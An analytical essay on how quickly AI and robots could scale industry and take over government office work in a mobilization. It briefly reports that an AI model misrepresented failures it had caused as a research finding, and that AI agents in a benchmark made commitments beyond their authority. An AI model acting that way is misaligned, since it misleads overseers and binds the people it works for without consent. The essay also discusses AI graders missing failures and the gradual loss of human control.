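All these numbers would change once robots could build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the organization Forethought, describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, using cameras and microphones to give each of them constant advice.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories.
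3. Machines on a tiny scale build almost anything that physics allows.

*The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the first stage might raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive and organizations three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as people who had lost office jobs took up manual work. A summary of the paper says this could happen within a few years.

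The wartime record gives reasons to doubt the tenfold figure. The United States moved millions of people into factories, had rival firms share their methods and gave them strong reasons to hurry. But total output rose by between 52 and 92 percent in five years, and Field finds that manufacturing productivity fell. AI could presumably manage factories much better than the War Production Board did, but doubling the workforce cannot double output without more steel and machines.

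Davidson and Hadshar estimate that in the second stage, the number of robots would at first double in roughly a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make, until each doubling took only days or weeks. They call their note rough and are not very confident in its conclusions.

*AI 2027* also estimates a doubling time of about a year, partly by comparing a factory's weight with the weight of what it makes. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons, so it produces its own weight in less than a year. But a car plant mostly assembles parts that other companies make from steel they buy, so a fair comparison would also include the weight of the mills, mines and power stations that supply it.

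In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast the whole system of industries could grow if robots and computers did all the work and every surplus went into expansion. He uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and data on the buildings and equipment each one needs. If $100 of buildings and machines can produce $61 worth of new ones in a year, after replacing whatever has worn out, the growth rate *g* is 0.61, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ *g*, or about 14 months.

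One of Binder's benchmarks assumes every plant is staffed around the clock, as in a wartime mobilization, with normal stops for maintenance. The table shows the doubling time as he adds each more realistic assumption to the previous ones.

| Assumption added | Current working hours | Wartime staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 months | 11 months |
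| Mining and energy become more expensive | 16 months | 12 months |
| Construction takes time | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months |

Wartime staffing therefore shortens the doubling time by roughly a quarter. Full automation, which Binder assumes from the start, matters much more.

These maximum rates also assume an economy that already produces the right mix of goods. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output today and would be 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition from today's economy, using energy production as a measure of the economy's size. With wartime staffing and no construction delays, energy production takes 2.4 years to double. Realistic delays raise this to about four years.

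The second part also tests the idea behind wartime conversion by allowing existing buildings and equipment to be taken apart and reused. Binder finds that this saves a few months at most. Much of the country's capital is housing, which is little help in making machines, and most of the rest is used to produce things people need. Living standards cannot fall in the model, whereas a government at war might let them. But letting people put off buying durable goods made almost no difference. Converting car plants could still speed up production of the first few million robots, even if it does little for the economy as a whole.

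In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026), Binder expects robot production to grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. He forecasts that electricity generation will double in about four years and again in another two. The first doubling would not be dramatically faster than the highest estimate of American economic growth during the Second World War. But the war economy then stopped growing, whereas Binder expects growth to speed up.

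Vasco Grilo, who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview with Binder, objects that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the tables can show what fully automated factories could do, but not whether anyone will manage to automate them fully.

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since moved its dates back but kept similar growth rates. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not step in to delay it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the scenario still has GDP growing about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, doubling in about 14 months, even though governments deliberately limit growth.

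### Could three years become one?

Suppose a share *s* of a three-year project consists of work that AI can do *k* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before:

new time = 3 × (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *k*) years

To finish a three-year project in one year, AI would have to eliminate two-thirds of the time, or do five-sixths of the work five times faster. If only half the time can be shortened, the project takes at least a year and a half, however intelligent the AI is.

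Ford's Willow Run plant took about 19 months to produce its first bomber and another 19 to reach full speed. Good planning, such as building the workers' housing first, could have saved a lot of that time. Tesla took eight months to start production in Shanghai, which shows that a large factory can now get started in less than half the time Ford needed.

Other delays at Willow Run came more from physical work. Most of the hours spent on the first round of design changes went to retooling, so an AI that did all the engineering instantly would have removed only 14 percent of them. Robots might eventually speed up the retooling too, but they would have to be built first.

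One year is therefore believable for a single plant that gets priority, but much less so for a whole industry. A single plant can take scarce tools and parts from others, as the atomic bomb project did. When every plant expands at once, the supply of those tools and parts limits how fast they can grow, as the supply of machine tools did in the United States in 1942.

Superintelligence would have greatly eased some wartime bottlenecks. An AI that could run thousands of plants would have made up for much of the shortage of experienced managers, and checking every plan against the supply of steel would have prevented many of the arguments over impossible production goals. But it could not have supplied the nickel that German jet engines needed, at least not quickly.

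Reducers could be a similar problem for the United States. Japanese companies have long led the industry, and the fastest-growing suppliers are in China. Even if the American government ordered its carmakers to convert, it couldn't make Chinese factories sell them reducers, just as it couldn't control the rubber plantations of Malaya in 1942.

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder explains why delays matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose factories produce *a* times their own value in new factories each year, but each new factory takes *T* years to start working. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

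*g* = *a* × e^(−*gT*)

With a delay of one year and *a* = 1, the economy doubles in about 15 months. If AI makes the factories ten times as productive, so that *a* = 10, the doubling time falls to about five months, which means growth is only three times as fast. AI could shorten the delay too, but concrete still has to harden and new chip plants need time to reduce their defects. Even so, Binder thinks cheaper, less durable equipment and older, more labour-intensive methods could cut the doubling time to four to eight months.

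On this evidence, a million robots a month one year after superintelligence seems optimistic. If they were all humanoids of Denain and Rivière's design, they would need 24 times as many planetary reducers as the world now makes. Simpler machines would be easier to build, and a million a month looks quite plausible after three years instead of one. The wartime record offers little support for a billion humanoids a year within five years, unless robots are already doing much of the building.

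Factories would also have to learn to use the robots. A delay of a few years would matter in a mobilization, which may last only four or five. Binder argues that such delays hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, which makes sense for a forecast of the whole century. Humanoids could take over existing workstations almost immediately, much as large electric motors once replaced steam engines without any change to the shafts and belts. Davidson and Hadshar expect larger gains later, when engineers stop designing equipment around the human body. American manufacturers took decades to make the equivalent change with electricity. AI could do the redesign far more quickly, but manufacturers would again have to scrap equipment that still worked.

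## How fast AI could take over office and government work under mobilization

An office has much less equipment to scrap than a factory. Tax officials, lawyers and purchasing clerks already do most of their work on computers, so AI could start on it without a new building or a single robot. The argument that a government in an emergency could hand over most of this work within a few years rests on five premises:

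1. Software needs no factories. Anyone with enough computers can run as many copies of an AI as they like.
2. Emergency powers can remove the legal and purchasing rules that slow adoption.
3. War takes people away from their desks, so offices need something to replace them.
4. AI is reliable enough to do the work.
5. Organizations can reorganize around AI before the emergency ends.

### How many workers' tasks could the computers cover?

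Copying an AI model is quick, but every copy needs chips to run on. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much human work OpenAI's chips could do. Epoch put the output of GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, at about 19 trillion tokens a day. (A token is a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long.) Epoch then converted those tokens into working days in two ways.

People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day:

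19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. That rate gives an estimate of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lay between 400,000 and 300 million.

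The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million people. Seven million is more than twice the workforce of the US Defense Department, including soldiers, but only about 4 percent of the American labour force.

Capacity is growing fast, though. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If OpenAI's capacity for running models grew at that rate, it would rise from the equivalent of 7 million workers to about 17 million after one year and more than 100 million after three. This assumes that newer models use as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did, but they could use more or fewer.

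The supply of computers would therefore limit how fast AI could take over all office work for some years, but probably not how fast it could take over government work. A government could also claim computing capacity now used for other purposes. Much of the world's AI computing capacity lies outside the leading labs, according to Epoch AI, and some of it runs services that a country at war could do without, such as recommender systems.

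Secret work is the main exception. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, says this work needs separate, specially protected computers. The department has asked for close to $30 billion for AI computing in the 2027 fiscal year, but Michael worries that a lack of electricity and local opposition to data centres will delay the new capacity. If so, the offices with the most to do in a war may have to wait longest for the computers they need.

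### Emergency powers and a supplier that said no

The US government's main legal tool for mobilizing industry is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examines what the act would allow a president to demand of an AI company. The simplest demand a president can make is that a company fill orders that promote national defence before any others, which is much how the priority ratings of 1940 worked.

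The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, but according to the law firm Jones Walker, this power has been little tested since the Korean War. President Biden used the Act to regulate AI, which makes it harder for a company to argue that the law does not cover AI at all. Some demands could still be unlawful. A court might well distinguish between ordering a company to sell its usual product first and ordering it to make a different one.

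A government can change its own rules more easily. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", though the country was not mobilizing in anything like the sense of 1942. Among other things, Hegseth ordered them to:

- make new AI models available within 30 days of their public release;
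- justify any refusal to share data with the department's AI office within seven days;
- set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law;
- put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

The limit on the board's power matters more outside the military. A board like this could shorten a security review or a purchasing procedure, but only Congress could cancel a taxpayer's legal right to appeal. In the 1940s, Congress took six months to pass a price control law.

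The contract clause led to an open conflict with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February Hegseth gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the government's terms. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to take the software anyway. By Friday they had apparently dropped that threat. According to Lawfare, they chose instead to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ban its products across the government.

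The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that a federal court in California had since found one version of the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court had upheld another version under a different law.

Carmakers also resisted at first in the 1940s, but the government needed almost all of them, whereas in 2026 it could turn to several other AI companies. One supplier's refusal can affect which AI a government uses, but it will probably not stop the government from using AI unless that supplier is far ahead of the rest.

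### From 80,000 users to 1.7 million

The Pentagon's department-wide AI platform, GenAI.mil, is the best current test of how fast a very large government organization can adopt AI. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Hegseth told the whole workforce by email that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day", as quoted in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

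| Date | People using AI at the department |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million |
| End of August 2026 | 1.7 million |

The last figure comes from Fortune (2026), and the others from Michael. The number of users doubled about every six weeks in the first half of 2026, then grew by only 13 percent over the summer. By then about half the workforce had tried it. The exact share depends on whether the workforce is 3 million people, Fortune's figure, or 3.5 million, Michael's.

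No 1940s wartime case reached so many office workers so quickly, except perhaps tax withholding. According to Michael, adoption was fast because people already used AI at home and knew what it could do. Before December they did not know where to find it at work or what the rules were, so the department removed both obstacles at once.

These numbers measure use rather than adoption. Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", but the later figure is simply a count of users. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that the army, navy, air force, marines and Space Force had all made GenAI.mil their preferred platform, after a mixed early reception. About 50,000 people had signed up for training by June, roughly one for every 30 users. Staff had also built more than 100,000 agents, which are AI programs set up for particular tasks. Nobody has shown how many of these agents are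 still in use or which procedures they replaced.

Michael's favourite example is the reports that Congress requires from the department. He says a report that took 200 hours of staff time now takes five. The number of required reports grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). But writing reports faster does not give Congress more time to read them, and someone still has to understand any that matter. Abolishing the unnecessary ones would save more than writing them faster.

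### Would there be a shortage of office workers?

A major war with a draft could leave offices short of staff, as happened in the 1940s. But in a national emergency without a draft, such as a race with China to build better AI, offices would not lose staff to the military, and AI might make some of their clerks redundant.

Even without a shortage of workers, offices could want AI because it costs less. In Epoch AI's example, an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. A race with another country could also give officials a reason to adopt AI quickly.

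A labour shortage would mainly reduce people's resistance to AI. The fear of unemployment that slowed the cuts in car production in 1941 disappeared once the country was short of workers. A clerk whose office adopts AI during a wartime labour shortage could probably find other work within weeks, but without the shortage would have good reason to go to a union or a member of Congress.

A labor shortage does not necessarily lead to automation. In the 1940s the US government handled its extra paperwork with more clerks and volunteers, because no machine could do the work of a ration board. Whether AI could do that work now depends on how reliable it is.

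### Half the tasks, every time

Epoch AI's staff tested six leading AI models on tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would an employee's (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. None of the tasks could be handed over, because a manager would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

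Newer models did better, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard for Epoch's employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65 percent. If the two sets of results are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points within a few weeks.

Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Its staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. Adoption may come in jumps, because an AI that meets 80 percent of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest, while one that meets close to 100 percent does not. Many tasks could reach that level at about the same time.

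Research tasks at a small institute are a hard test, and most government work is more routine. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to that work. It places AI agents in simulated organizations for a working day, in 60 occupations from customer service to auditing, with other AI models playing their colleagues. The 100 tasks were technically easy, but it was hard for an agent to know what it could decide, promise or reveal.

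GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent, succeeded in 68 percent of single attempts. Over three attempts at each task, the results were:

| Result | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Succeeded every time | 50% |
| Succeeded once or twice | 34% |
| Never succeeded | 16% |

In one task, an AI agent acted as a television programming director who had to tell an advertiser that its show had lost its slot. In two of three attempts, the agent offered a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. The email was easy to write, but the agent had no authority to make the offer, and nobody could fully undo it once the advertiser had received it. On average, the models passed 93 percent of the technical checks but only 61 percent of the checks on discretion and fairness. Giving a model more time to think reduced its failures to act by 30 percent, but its failures to hold back by only 10 percent.

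This is less damning for government work than it sounds, even though so much there depends on who has the authority to decide. Barres and colleagues also had 54 professionals do the same jobs, and the average AI agent did better than the professionals on everything except discretion, where it did no better. The researchers also kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, so AI should be able to handle a larger share of ordinary work than of these tasks.

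The failures also follow a pattern. If they had been random, the agent, which succeeds 68 percent of the time, would have got only 32 percent of tasks right three times in a row. It got 50 percent, so some tasks are dependably safe to delegate and others are not, and an office with time to experiment could learn which ones.

The lack of good automatic checking is more worrying. Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade attempts without the official list of checks, and four of them missed more than half of the failures. For now a government could not safely replace the clerks with one AI and their supervisor with another. Copies of the same model would also tend to make the same mistake in thousands of offices, much as every Mark 14 torpedo had the same faults.

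Unreliable AI can still save a lot of time if people check it. Take Michael's 200-hour report. Suppose AI drafts it in five hours, a person spends 40 hours checking it, and one draft in three is so bad that someone has to start again. The average is then 5 + 40 + 200 ÷ 3, or about 112 hours, a little over half the original time. (The 40 hours and the one in three are invented.)

How much error a government will accept depends on what it fears. The navy put the proximity fuze into production when only half of the fuzes worked, because a dud was no worse than the old kind of shell. Hegseth's strategy applies similar reasoning to AI: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That reasoning may be defensible for drafting job descriptions, but a wrong decision about a pension or a target harms someone who would have been better off under the old procedure.

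### Can organizations change in time?

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, give the strongest historical reason to doubt that AI could take over this work quickly. They argue that writers on military technology have paid too much attention to narrow inventions, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, and that AI is more like electricity. It is a general-purpose technology that keeps improving, has a wide variety of uses, and has its full effect only when other things change around it.

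Armed forces were slow to adopt electricity. The main inventions date from the 1870s and 1880s, but their military uses took many decades to reach the different branches and were still spreading after the First World War. A country also needed engineers and an electrical industry. Russia pioneered the jamming of enemy radio signals in battle in 1904, but fell behind Britain in the military use of electricity overall.

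If Ding and Dafoe are right, most wartime successes are poor guides to AI. Penicillin, the proximity fuze and the atomic bomb each had one use. Radar for air defence had far fewer uses than electricity, yet the RAF still needed years of exercises to organize around it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about AI in general. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that better models do not automatically make AI spread faster, because people, organizations and laws can change only so fast. They expect AI's spread to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

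The adoption data fit their view less well. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 40 percent of American employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent two years earlier. The report compares this with the internet, which took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. AI spread so fast because people can use it by typing ordinary sentences and because it runs on existing equipment, whereas electricity first needed power stations and wiring.

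But the same report supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Businesses that connected Claude directly to their own software used it to automate tasks in 77 percent of cases. For complex work, however, the AI needed the right background information, which was often scattered across the company. The report suggests that collecting it may require expensive changes to the company's data systems and organization. Government departments have the same problem, with older systems and stricter rules about who can see what.

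Expert forecasts do not settle how quickly AI could take over this work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that full automation of labour would take until 2116. This 69-year gap is weak evidence for slow diffusion. The second date had moved 48 years closer since the previous survey, so the respondents evidently had no firm basis for it.

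In his strategy, Hegseth asks the department to work out how it would have designed its procedures if AI had existed at the time, and then to rebuild them that way. Factories made a similar change when they replaced shafts and belts with a separate motor for each machine. A secretary can order such a reorganization, but the department still has to figure out how to do it.

AI may help to supply that knowledge. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI could speed up its own spread by figuring out how to use it well, as skilled workers did for earlier technologies. Unlike an electric motor, an AI can read a department's manuals, propose a new procedure, write the training material and answer questions about it at any hour.

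AI cannot do much about the parts of office and government work that depend on agreement. In the wartime disputes over metal, for example, AI could have calculated the allocations in seconds, but the generals would still have objected to them.

In an emergency, AI would therefore probably take over different kinds of office work at very different speeds. Giving everyone access takes months, as GenAI.mil shows. Drafting, translating, summarizing and sorting could depend on AI within a year or two, since a person can check the result and the surrounding procedure hardly changes. Decisions that bind people, such as tax assessments and benefit claims, would take longer because handing them to AI requires changes to laws, records and the right to appeal. The wartime cases suggest roughly two to four years for these decisions if the AI is reliable by then, although none is a close match.

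### Fifteen years, seven or four?

A simple calculation can illustrate, though not forecast, how wartime acceleration might affect adoption. New technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again when only the hardest cases remain. Suppose AI's share of office tasks would rise from 10 percent to 90 percent in 15 years of peace.

On the most common kind of S-curve, the odds (the share of tasks that AI does divided by the share that it does not) grow by a constant factor each year. As AI's share rises from 10% to 90%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. Over 15 years, that is a yearly factor of 81^(1/15), or about 1.34.

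Denain and Rivière found that wartime demand multiplied the yearly growth factor of production by 1.4 to 2.2. If a mobilization did the same to the odds, the time needed would be

years = ln 81 ÷ ln(1.34 × *m*)

where *m* is the wartime multiplier. With *m* = 1.4 the answer is about 7 years, and with *m* = 2.2 it is about 4.

| AI's share of office tasks | Peacetime | *m* = 1.4 | *m* = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
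| At the start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After 2 years | 17% | 28% | 49% |
| After 4 years | 26% | 58% | 89% |
| After 7 years | 46% | 90% | over 99% |

If a war lasted as long as the Second World War, the shift of office and government work to AI would be a little over half complete by the end at the lower multiplier and nearly complete at the higher one.

There is good reason to distrust the calculation, because it treats the emergency as a fixed boost that is largely independent of how difficult the change is. That seems wrong for reorganizing a government. If office work were twice as hard to change, so that the peacetime transition took 30 years instead of 15, the formula would give about 9 years and 5 years, hardly more than before. If mobilization instead made every transition 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast, a 15-year transition would take about 7 to 11 years.

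The ratios also come from factories, where a government that wants more tanks can pay for another production line and count the tanks it makes. Offices have to change their routines one by one, and paying for more AI does not make them do it. The factories were also making products that people already knew how to make, whereas few organizations have yet learned to run mainly on AI.

But four years would be too long if reliable AI could fit into existing jobs as easily as people log in to a website. Software doesn't need the steel and machine tools that tanks did. In six months, the odds that someone at the Defense Department was using AI rose about 32-fold, far more than even the higher multiplier would produce.

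### Would a government take the work back?

A fast takeover of office work could weaken people's control over their future, even if no AI seizes power. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that states, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has to keep them reasonably content, and officials can refuse an outrageous order. If AI does the work, fights the wars and produces most of the wealth, that dependence disappears. People could still vote, but those in power would have much less reason to care what voters wanted.

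Kulveit and colleagues imagine this happening through many small steps that each make sense on their own. A mobilization could compress those steps into a few years and provide a strong justification for each one. Much of the work would be secret, and critics would look unpatriotic.

One reason to think the arrangement would outlast the emergency is that emergency laws can do so. Congress created the Defense Production Act 76 years ago to mobilize industry for war. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that it has become a general tool for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy, under an ever wider definition of national defence.

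Most of the wartime controls of the 1940s ended, including rationing and price control, which were a nuisance. Tax withholding stayed because it was convenient. AI that drafts reports and processes claims cheaply would be much more like withholding, which suggests that offices would keep using it after the mobilization ended.

Handing government work to AI might be harder to reverse than rationing was. When the government closed the ration boards, shopkeepers went back to selling sugar. To take tax assessment back from AI, a government would have to rehire and train thousands of assessors, years after the last experienced ones had left. Officials also tend to add uses for AI. Michael says the department is "starting out with simpler use cases" and will move on to more sophisticated ones as it gains experience.

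The opposing argument is that governments guard their authority. The US government gave up most of its wartime controls after 1945, partly under pressure from voters. Automated decisions about pensions or taxes could easily become as unpopular as meat rationing. A sudden handover in wartime is also easier to notice than a slow one, and parliaments can give emergency measures an end date. Officials have so far kept at least one decision from AI. According to Michael, people still choose the military's targets "independent of AI", and AI could then advise on when to strike.

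The dispute with Anthropic supports this case up to a point. Hegseth refused to let a supplier decide what the military could do with its AI, and the government showed it was willing to ban a leading model from every department. But the Pentagon offered its staff ChatGPT and Grok alongside Gemini rather than returning the work to people. The government's ability to switch suppliers gives it power over them, but does not mean it can manage without AI.

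It also matters who regains control. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, see the department's AI programme as a "reconfiguration of decision-making authority". A defence secretary who can direct a million AI agents, none of which will leak or resign, may have more control than any predecessor, and the public might have less.

People can delegate a task permanently and still control how it is done. Employers have withheld income tax for more than 80 years, and Congress still changes the rates when it chooses. People would lose control only if they could no longer tell what the system was doing, or could no longer change it when they disagreed. AI models have done poorly at spotting each other's failures, which is a bad sign for control because it suggests that oversight will depend on experienced people for some time.

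After an emergency, AI would probably keep doing routine paperwork, while decisions that visibly hurt people would be more likely to return to officials. A government could protect its ability to change course by keeping some offices running without AI. But in a labour shortage, the staff of those offices would be among the first people it wanted to move elsewhere.
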